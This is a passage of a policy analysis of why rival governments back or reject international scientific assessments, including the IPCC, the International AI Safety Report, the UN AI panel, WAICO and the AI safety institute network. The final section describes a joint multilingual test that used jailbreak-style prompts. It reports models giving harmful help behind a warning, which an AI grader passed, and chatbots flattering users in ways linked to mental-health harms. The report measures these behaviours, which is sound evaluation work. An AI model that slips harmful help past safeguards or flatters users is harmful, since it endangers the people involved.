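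A rival state that helps write the rules can get a veto or a lasting seat. It also learns how the body works, which clauses other governments fought over, and which they left vague on purpose. Koremenos and colleagues regard reducing uncertainty among members as a major function of institutions. That ought to matter most between states that hide things from each other, though what they learn by helping write the rules is hard to separate from what they would have learned through spies and embassies.

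Even minor founding choices can last a long time. N. Sundararaman, an American aviation scientist on loan to WMO, had started his career on an American assessment that covered science, impacts and policy together, and he pressed for the new IPCC to do the same. At the panel's first session, Tolba suggested three groups, one for each subject. The IPCC changed the tasks of two of them in 1992, but it still has three groups.

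The IPCC's authorship has also been slow to change. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that, across several recent IPCC reports, 42 per cent of authors came from Europe and 19 per cent from North America and the Caribbean. Africa, Asia and Latin America together supplied less than a third, although they have more than three-quarters of the world's people. According to CIPS's *Whose Views?*, the reports' legitimacy depends partly on countries feeling that their own scientists took part. China and India still take part in the panel, where they have a say over every line of a summary, though one would expect them to reject the reports if authorship were the main consideration. A say over the text may therefore count for more than the drafters' nationality.

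An assessment can still recover from a bad start. Clark and colleagues argue that rules on participation, framing and scope allow an assessment to become salient, credible and legitimate enough to have influence. Members can revise such rules, as the IPCC did when it tightened peer review and guaranteed places to authors from developing countries. The early rules still matter, partly because they determine who can demand revisions.

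### Do experts do better without governments?

In Peter Haas's theory, networks of experts matter more than founders or votes. He calls such a network an epistemic community if its members agree on the causes of a problem and on what counts as evidence about it. The members advise governments in several countries, and so bring those governments closer to one view. This gives governments a reason to keep out of the experts' work. Skodvin cites Haas and his co-author Stevens for the claim that science has more potential influence the more independent it is of policy.

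The Advisory Group is strong evidence against that claim, since it was about as independent as such a body can be. The physicists and seismologists at Geneva in 1959 shared much of their training but still divided by nationality. The seismologists who began working together in 1976 did come to resemble an epistemic community, but they did so over twenty years, with a mandate from governments and the same instruments and data. Rivals probably can't count on having such a community at the start, but they may be able to build one if they keep the same people working together for long enough.

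Personal reputation doesn't fit neatly into any of these explanations. Hughes (2024), in *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC*, criticises scholars of the panel for concentrating on science and politics at the expense of other social dynamics. Bolin chaired the IPCC for its first nine years, and Dahlman led the seismologists from 1983. Perhaps governments trusted these two familiar Swedes more than any rule, which the table would not show.

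### Which parts of an origin count

Of the features of an institution's origins, who wrote the rules has the best evidence behind it, above all whether the rules let a rival block a decision or a sentence in a report. The IPCC differs from the Advisory Group in this respect, as the IAEA does from Euratom. When a state joins seems to matter mainly because the rules are still open to change early on. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA's drafters after a complete text already existed, but early enough to change who sat on the Board.

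Who appoints the experts is the next most important factor. Rivals did want their own experts included, but this protected nobody when one side controlled the evidence, as in Korea. Who proposed the institution seems to matter less than one might expect, because the Soviet Union joined both the IAEA and the IPCC even though Washington was behind them. Money has the least consistent effect. Equal contributions didn't keep the United States in IIASA, and the seismologists used data from a Norwegian centre that the Americans had paid for. But Pugwash gave up Cyrus Eaton's money because of how he looked to Americans, so a conspicuous patron can do harm.

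It is fairly safe to conclude that no origin, however balanced, will keep a government cooperating when it expects a finding to harm it badly. Russia's conduct over Syria and New START and China's over Covid-19 all suggest this. Governments probably also neglect assessments they had no part in, but this is less certain because the evidence is limited to two neglected bodies and the better-received ones that followed them. How much origins matter between military rivals is mostly guesswork. Euratom is the only case here in which a rival plainly rejected competent work because of who had organised it, and the Soviet Union had more reason to fear West Germany than most states have to fear anyone.

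## Why did China back the International AI Safety Report in 2026 when the United States did not?

The United States stopped backing the *International AI Safety Report* after the first edition, while China continued. Britain, a close American ally, organised the report, so if governments simply distrusted whatever their rivals' allies organised, China would have been the one to refuse. Neither government seems to have explained its decision in public, so their reasons have to be inferred from what Britain asked them to support, what had changed since the first edition, and what else the two governments were refusing at the time.

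### Two statements at Bletchley Park

China and the United States were among the 28 countries that met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they and the European Union accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the summit that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to BusinessCloud. A summary of the science would not threaten that right, because it would not tell any country what to build.

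On the second day, the British hosts issued two statements. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) announced an international report on the most advanced AI, which China and other countries agreed to support. Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio as chair and would set up the secretariat. The international report would summarise existing research but not recommend policies.

The other statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covered testing new models for dangerous abilities, including those relevant to national security. The United States, nine other countries and the EU took part, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but China did not. The participants wanted to work with "other governments with aligned interests" and to share the results where they safely could.

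Britain let China take part in summarizing published science but not in the tests. Chinese scientists could already read the published papers, but the tests would produce information about American and British models that China could not easily get for itself.

### Two editions and the updates between them

The British government published the report's rules on 1 February 2024, and an interim version came out that May for the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described the report as "mandated" by more than 30 countries, including China and the United States. Trump's officials had hardly had time to consider it, so the American backing of the first edition came from the previous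 administration.

Bengio (2025) explains in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was changing too fast for one report a year, so the team also released shorter updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in Delhi. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks that arise with the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

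### Who writes and who decides

When Britain announced the panel of national nominees in February 2024, a UK government press release promised that every country behind the Bletchley Declaration would "have a hand in its writing". The rules published that day give them much less than that. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and in the second edition's own account of its review, the process works like this:

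1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers draft, and outside specialists read the early drafts.
3. The panel comments on a combined draft, as do the senior advisers, companies and campaigning organisations. The panel meets at least twice for each report.
4. The secretariat collects the panel's comments. It and the chair look for consensus, and where they cannot find it the chair decides, down to the wording.
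5. The panel sees a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Unlike at the IPCC, which British officials called the report's inspiration, governments do not approve the report's text line by line. The rules don't give a reason, but it was probably the timetable. The first version was due by the end of June 2024, less than five months after the rules were published, and an approval session among some 30 governments could have used up most of that time. Leaving governments out also let Britain claim, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there had been no government influence over the content.

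A government on the panel cannot veto the report's wording, but it does not approve that wording either, so it can disown the findings more easily than it could those of an IPCC summary.

China is poorly represented among the report's writers. The second edition lists 33 writers under Bengio. Nine work at American universities, and only one, Kwan Yee Ng, belongs to a Chinese organisation, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among the senior advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts, but no Chinese company is listed as a reviewer.

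### What a country gives when it backs the report

In practice, a country backs the International AI Safety Report by naming someone to its advisory panel and letting its own name appear. The report's office used "backed" in its press release to describe the panel, which "over 30 countries and international organisations" had nominated (International AI Safety Report, 2026). News coverage described the second edition as "backed" by China, which did not sign a treaty or issue a declaration.

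The nearest thing to an obligation is a statement on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page about the panel, updated in July 2025, that the panel "will share and promote the findings" in members' own countries. The page also lists every nominee, including Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for China and Abby Warren, a lawyer in the Department of Commerce, for the United States.

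Nominating a professor probably committed China to less than nominating an official would have. Yi Zeng works for a state academy, but the Chinese government could describe his comments as his own views as a scientist. Comments from Warren would have been harder to separate from her department's views. However, many countries besides the United States also sent officials.

### What is known about the American refusal

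On the day of publication, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to support it. The Department of Commerce, which the first edition had named, did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. There is little else on the public record, and it isn't clear whether American officials objected to something in the text or were simply avoiding international commitments.

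The lists of panel members help to date the US decision. The July 2025 list covered 30 countries, including the United States, plus the EU, the UN and the OECD. The 25 November update of *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel of 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, gives the total as 29, and only the United States had left. If the November description was up to date, the United States left in the ten weeks before publication, but someone may have copied the description from an earlier document without checking it.

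### The British origin explains little

Almost nothing about the report's origin changed between the two editions. The second had the same Bletchley mandate, division of power and nomination system. Britain still hosted the secretariat, at the institute it had renamed the AI Security Institute, and the British state still owned the copyright.

The British government described the rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel", which would include China's nominee. But it published them on the day it announced the panel, so the nominees can have had little part in drafting them, even if they later accepted them.

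The report's origin did not change, so it cannot explain why the United States changed its mind. It also gives the wrong prediction for China, which backed a body designed by an American ally. This counts against the idea that rivals care most about who wrote the rules, but the AI report is a weak test of that idea because China risked little by taking part. The Soviet Union refused to rely on Euratom's inspectors because a mistake might have let West Germany build a bomb. If Bengio's writers were wrong about something, China would lose very little by having a professor on the panel.

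Some evidence suggests that China would prefer a different arrangement for anything more important than the Report. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes a proposal for a global AI safety framework centred on the UN rather than on Britain or a group of like-minded countries. Yi Zeng, who is also connected with the Report, helped lead the proposal with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They presented it in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. The proposal is not official Chinese policy, but a plan that contradicted official policy would be unlikely to appear at that conference.

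### Washington had changed

The American refusal was one of several. In February 2025, a few weeks after the report's first edition, the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Vice-President JD Vance ended his speech there by warning that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes "never pays off in the long term", according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Britain, which founded the report, did not sign either.

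Less than four weeks before the AI report's second edition, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, which Washington had largely designed and whose summaries it could block. The AI report is British and gives governments no veto, but the administration turned away from both within a month. A more American origin or a stronger say over the text probably would not have kept the United States on the AI panel.

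Still, a change of president cannot be the whole explanation. Warren was on the panel in July 2025, almost six months into Trump's term, and American officials were still sending comments on the second edition after that. Perhaps officials in the Commerce Department thought the work was worthwhile and someone more senior disagreed, though there is no direct evidence of this. American agencies split in much the same way over climate assessment in 1986.

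The content of the report's second edition offers little support to either the administration's critics or its defenders. Bengio and colleagues had removed bias and environmental impacts, two subjects that Trump's officials generally had little patience for, so on those points the second edition should have been easier to accept than the first. They kept the discussion of how humans might lose control of AI systems and noted that companies' safety measures remained mostly voluntary. An administration opposed to regulation might have disliked both, but the report did not call for regulation.

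Another possibility, suggested by Vance's remark, is that the administration did not want to be listed alongside China. This seems doubtful as a general rule, because in September 2026 the administration agreed to a dialogue with Beijing about AI risks. It may have objected more to multilateral documents than to working with China.

### Backing was cheap, and so was refusing

China could support the second edition while giving up almost nothing. The report recommends no policies, its disclaimer separates the writers' views from those of the governments involved, and supporting it would not open Chinese laboratories to inspection.

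The text was not especially flattering to China, however. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies cannot recall an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. China's best-known models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, are open-weight. The state-owned newspaper China Daily printed the warning anyway, in Xu's *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (2026), alongside more welcome material such as the estimate that China produced 24.2 per cent of notable AI models in 2024. Xu was writing from Washington but did not mention that the United States had refused to back the report, which suggests that the newspaper was not mainly interested in embarrassing the Americans.

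Two days after the report's second edition appeared, governments at a summit in Spain considered a declaration on military uses of AI. About a third of the countries attending agreed to it, but China and the United States did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That week, China was willing to be named on a scientific survey but not to join a pledge about its armed forces. This supports the view that China backed the report partly because doing so committed it to little, though it may have had particular objections to the military text.

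Backing the report required equally little of both governments, so a small difference in what they wanted could explain why they chose differently. Beijing wanted to be seen taking part. The Carnegie Endowment observed in June 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the need to coordinate internationally. Its analysts thought Beijing supported its own new AI safety body mainly because it wanted a part in the global discussion. This is informed conjecture, but the same motive would explain why China stayed on Bengio's panel. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official Chinese statements going back to 2017, though MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has reason to look for encouraging ones.

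The United States also lost little by refusing to back the report. Anyone can read it, and American companies and academics went on contributing to it. The refusal kept American policy consistent and left the government with fewer multilateral texts to explain at home.

The change of government in Washington explains the American decision better than anything else on record. China had no reason to follow the United States because backing the report required little. The case provides almost no evidence that China trusts the British arrangements.

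### Has either government relied on it?

Neither government is known to have based a policy on the report. In 2026 President Xi Jinping called for constantly improved measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI, one of the report's main subjects, but nothing shows that he got the idea there. Chinese officials had their own sources, such as their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which dates from 2025, before the report's second edition. Xu notes that the report cites this framework, so the only documented influence is that of Chinese policy on the report.

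Other backers have also mostly publicised the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page summarises the second edition and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. India's technology minister contributed a foreword that tied AI safety to fair access to computing power and data for developing countries. This suggests that governments find the report respectable, and perhaps useful in arguments at home.

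U.S. officials may have privately used the report's sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons even though their department did not endorse it.

### A temporary home

When the first edition came out, the British government said it would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The choice was to draw on talks at the UN and among the AI safety institutes. Bengio was to remain chair for 2025. A year later, he was still chair and the secretariat was still at the UK AI Security Institute. Britain has since withdrawn the first edition from its website and directs readers to a separate site, where it says future reports will appear. No date or chair for a third edition seems to be public as of early December 2026.

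Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel (UN, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). This might make it easier to divide the work between the two bodies or harder to justify having both. If the report moved to a new institution, it would probably need new rules, and China, which has a nominee on the panel, would be well placed to ask for a part in writing them. The United States gave up that position when it took its name off the report.

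## Do the UN panel on AI and China's new AI organisation have origins that rivals accept?

Britain had the UN partly in mind when it spoke of finding a permanent international home for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with 28 other states. China supports both bodies. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members and has not joined WAICO.

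### An expert panel without a plenary

Governments decided to create the UN panel in September 2024, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how it would work, and the Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), provides for:

- 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years under two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country;
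- one report a year, which reviews existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", plus shorter briefs on particular subjects;
- support from existing UN staff and budgets, along with voluntary donations that have to be public.

The UN panel is not allowed to work on military AI. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), excluded military uses only from the resolution itself, but the final text extends the exclusion to everything the panel does. The panel's remit is therefore narrower than that of its Cold War predecessor, a committee that the UN General Assembly asked in 1955 to study fallout from weapons tests that its own members were conducting.

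The dispute over government influence ended with vague text that let both sides claim they had protected what mattered to them. On the day of adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, warned that their "considerable flexibility" did not mean they had given up their core priorities, including a meaningful part in AI governance. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

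Tony Oweke, the former UN negotiator, compares the panel with the IPCC and IPBES in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Unlike them, the AI panel has no plenary of member states. It has one year for each report, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and an IPBES cycle about three. Oweke points out that the longer cycles leave time for extensive review, and that the AI panel's short briefs will get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

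In February 2026, while the UN panel's working methods were still unsettled, Britain's delegate urged its new members to "agree between themselves" how to draft reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they decided. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no formal way to change the wording of the panel's reports.

### Choosing the forty

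The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call for candidates and proposed 40 for the Assembly to appoint. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to an Associated Press story on the Inquirer site. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. The digital office helped to choose the members even though governments had declined to let it run the panel's secretariat, partly because, as Oweke explains, UN offices compete with each other for mandates and money.

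The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The United States and China can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, although they contain about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the panel's first report. The limit makes the panel fairer to other countries, but a government that regards AI as a strategic asset might see it as a way for outsiders to judge its industry.

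Governments did agree on one kind of independence, from large technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but disclosure does not stop anyone from serving. Excluding these people would deprive the panel of knowledge about the most capable models that companies have and academics lack. Still, employees of American firms hold at least twice as many seats as Chinese citizens are allowed to hold.

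### Washington asks for a vote

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She urged the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She objected to the panel's "nontransparent" selection and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

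The panel cannot regulate and is not allowed to prescribe policy, so the complaint about regulation does not describe it well. The complaint is more plausible as a prediction, because the panel's findings could well feed into rules. The resolution also set up a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are supposed to seek agreement among governments on priorities for governing AI.

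The complaint about selection has some substance. Governments had to accept or reject the list as a whole, so none could block an individual. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. It could express those reservations only by abstaining on all 40 experts. Under the early IAEA rules, a state could refuse any inspector.

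Washington had not objected this strongly in August 2025, when it let the founding resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions. American officials were evidently willing to oppose a resolution alone that day, but chose not to do so over AI.

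The panel's rules did not change in the next six months, but Guterres picked its members during that time, which could explain the complaint about selection. The vote also fits the administration's wider retreat from international bodies, including the IPCC and Bengio's report.

China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. China gave up little by supporting the panel, since the panel will not inspect Chinese laboratories or discuss Chinese weapons.

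### A warning, and a meeting about something else

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, are the co-chairs. Their central warning in the report is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may find that it is too late by the time the evidence is clear.

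The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe mental health harms. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work. Tanner and colleagues cite a critique, published a week after the report, in which Jason Tucker and four co-authors argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

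The Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and campaigners. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The panel had therefore led with a warning about something many governments did not consider their most urgent concern. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed partly because it did not answer its readers' questions. The AI panel is better protected against this because its mandate covers AI's opportunities as well as its risks.

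The United States voted against appointing the UN panel, but five months later it attended the meeting where the panel presented its findings. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

Officials and experts at a meeting convened by Brookings later that month disagreed about what the Geneva discussions had achieved. Some thought the discussions had given developing countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found them abstract. Participants also saw the UN report and the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence of convergence, because both cover risks such as biosecurity and both find gaps in how developers measure risk. But Bengio led both reports, so their overlap is weaker evidence than it looks.

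### An organisation devised by one state

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has analysed the founding agreement, calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". According to Stan (2026), no country had formally announced that it would join until the signing on 16 July 2026.

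The 29 signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and called China the first to ratify, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it.

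No member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies has signed. India stayed out too, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*. Its absence is notable because it often speaks for developing countries, WAICO's main audience, and had contributed a foreword to Bengio's report. India is also China's military rival. Some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed WAICO as largely for show and wrongly said it had few African participants. Ten of the 29 original signatories are African, according to the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

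China's foreign ministry, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives WAICO's aim as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Under the agreement, the organisation is to:

- match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it;
- build members' capacity to use AI;
- coordinate AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint work on open-source AI;
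- support the UN's own work on AI governance.

President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Outside experts disagree about why China wants the organisation. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is using it to make state control of information look normal. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová thinks it mostly formalises projects that China already runs with individual countries. Both could be right, since governments that adopt Chinese models and training may also pick up Chinese standards.

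### Could WAICO assess risks?

WAICO currently has no assessment role. One of its stated purposes is to address AI's risks collectively, but its listed functions do not include reviewing evidence, testing models or carrying out inspections. Its two organs are a Council of member states and a Secretariat. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could add a scientific panel later.

If it did, the Council's voting rules would matter. Two-thirds of the members must be present. They try to reach consensus, and failing that, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. The United States could join and still be outvoted on who wrote a report or what it covered. China could formally be outvoted too, though it is the host and the most technically advanced member. When only three states have ratified, any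 two of them could decide for the organisation.

IPCC members, by contrast, can delay a summary until they accept its wording. A state that joins WAICO late could still help write the Council's rules of procedure, which the agreement leaves open, but not the voting rule.

### Does universal membership win rivals?

The table compares the two bodies by the five parts of an origin.

| Part of the origin | UN scientific panel on AI | WAICO |
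|---|---|---|
| Proposer | UN member states, in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 | China's premier, in 2025 |
| Authors of the rules | The General Assembly, which left the working methods open | Mainly China; the Council will write the rules of procedure |
| Funder and host | Existing UN budgets and public donations; UN staff | Members' contributions, donations the Council approves and project income; Shanghai |
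| Appointer of experts | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly votes on it | No expert panel |
| Rival's entry | The US and China could both negotiate from the start | The US could apply now that the text is final |

The UN panel's origins were about as inclusive as possible. Washington could negotiate while the rules were still open, the same opportunity that let the Soviet Union reshape the IAEA's Board, but it rejected the panel anyway. American officials could cite the panel's inclusiveness as a reason, because a body that admits every government admits those they call authoritarian on equal terms. A narrower membership might have reassured Washington, but the panel would have lost China's support and probably that of many developing countries.

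Universal membership seems to have done more to win over non-rival countries than rivals. The EU had wanted the panel kept away from governments and the Group of 77 had wanted it closer to them, but both welcomed the appointments. No state could complain that it had not been consulted. However, the 193 governments reached agreement partly by avoiding the hardest questions, including military AI and who controls the panel's procedures. That makes the panel easy to tolerate but gives rivals less reason to rely on it.

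The case for universal membership is stronger in the long run. A future American administration could start using the panel's reports without joining anything or admitting a past mistake, because the United States already belongs to the Assembly that appoints the experts. The Soviet Union's permanent seat at the IAEA made it similarly easy for it to change its position in 1963.

WAICO provides much weaker evidence because it has not yet issued any findings for states to accept or reject. Neither India nor any Western power is a member, which suggests that a founder's identity matters and fits the idea that rivals avoid each other's institutions. But Vietnam joined despite its long-running territorial dispute with China. Perhaps Vietnam valued the training and technology on offer more than India did.

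China has been careful not to present WAICO as a competitor to the UN. Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative on AI governance. Beijing can therefore support the UN panel's evidence and still have its own forum for rules and technology. Magliveras thinks that if WAICO ever produced binding rules, its work could also influence the UN's, which would give Washington another reason to keep its distance.

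### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

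He had been moving towards this for some time. In September, after several AI executives had called for a slowdown, he warned that voluntary pauses would not work if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The day after his Bridgetown speech, he told the Security Council that the scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. He wanted countries to agree next on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

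The panel cannot do that further work under its present mandate, which is to review existing research. Verification would require access to companies' and governments' systems, which nobody has granted the UN. Rivals would therefore have to concede much more under the framework than they do under the panel. In February American officials refused to cede authority to the panel even though it had no authority over them, so they would probably find independent oversight much harder to accept.

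The summit's own response instead emphasised developing countries' access to AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. But the summit's formal statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of computer chips. Governments had shown the same priorities in Geneva.

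Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, before the deadline. He had become more outspoken about AI as his term drew to a close, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, where the panel will present its next report. In the session that opens that September, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, and the United States will have one vote and no veto.

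## Can the network of AI safety institutes work without China?

President Trump's administration refused to back Bengio's report, voted against the UN panel and ordered a withdrawal from the IPCC, but it has stayed in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a smaller group of ten AI safety institutes that does not include China. The network's members have run tests and agreed on methods without China, but it is much less clear that anyone in Beijing would rely on their results. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began direct talks about testing.

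### How the members came together

Britain and the United States announced the first institutes in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They mainly test models for dangerous uses, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

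Ten countries and the EU announced a network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website. China was not among them, and it had not been part of the safety-testing group at Bletchley Park either. By the time the institutes first met, in San Francisco that November, Germany and Italy were no longer listed and Kenya had been added. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

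China's absence had a practical cause as well as a political one, since it had no official institute to send to the San Francisco meeting. Elmgren and Guest raised the issue that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, is not a member either, although the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu. So rivalry with the United States may not be the only thing that keeps a country out.

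In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network, leaving out the word "safety". The American institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### What the members tested together

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three joint tests that the network has published. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. Two larger exercises followed in 2025. One tested how well safeguards work in different languages, and the other tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task.

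| | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and leaks); Britain (cyberattacks) |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | For fraud and leaks, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, both unnamed |
| Languages | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Nine, including Mandarin |
| Average share of acceptable or safe results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% (fraud and leaks) |
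| Disagreement between AI and human graders | Up to 18.9% (Japanese) | 15–36% for one AI grader, 23–41% for the other |

In the language test described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. Some were requests for help with violent crime, fraud or plagiarism, and others were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. The two models answered, a third model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked the grades.

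The AI grader often failed to flag answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model mentioned legal concerns but also explained what the test required. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human grader rejected it. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and in all the languages they were weakest against attempts to trick the model.

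No Chinese institution took part, so an Australian team checked the Mandarin results itself and a Canadian team handled Cantonese. The Canadians judged answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts useless, including one about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has expired in Canada. About 90 per cent of native Cantonese speakers live in southern and south-eastern China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably ask why Canadian law set the standard for their language.

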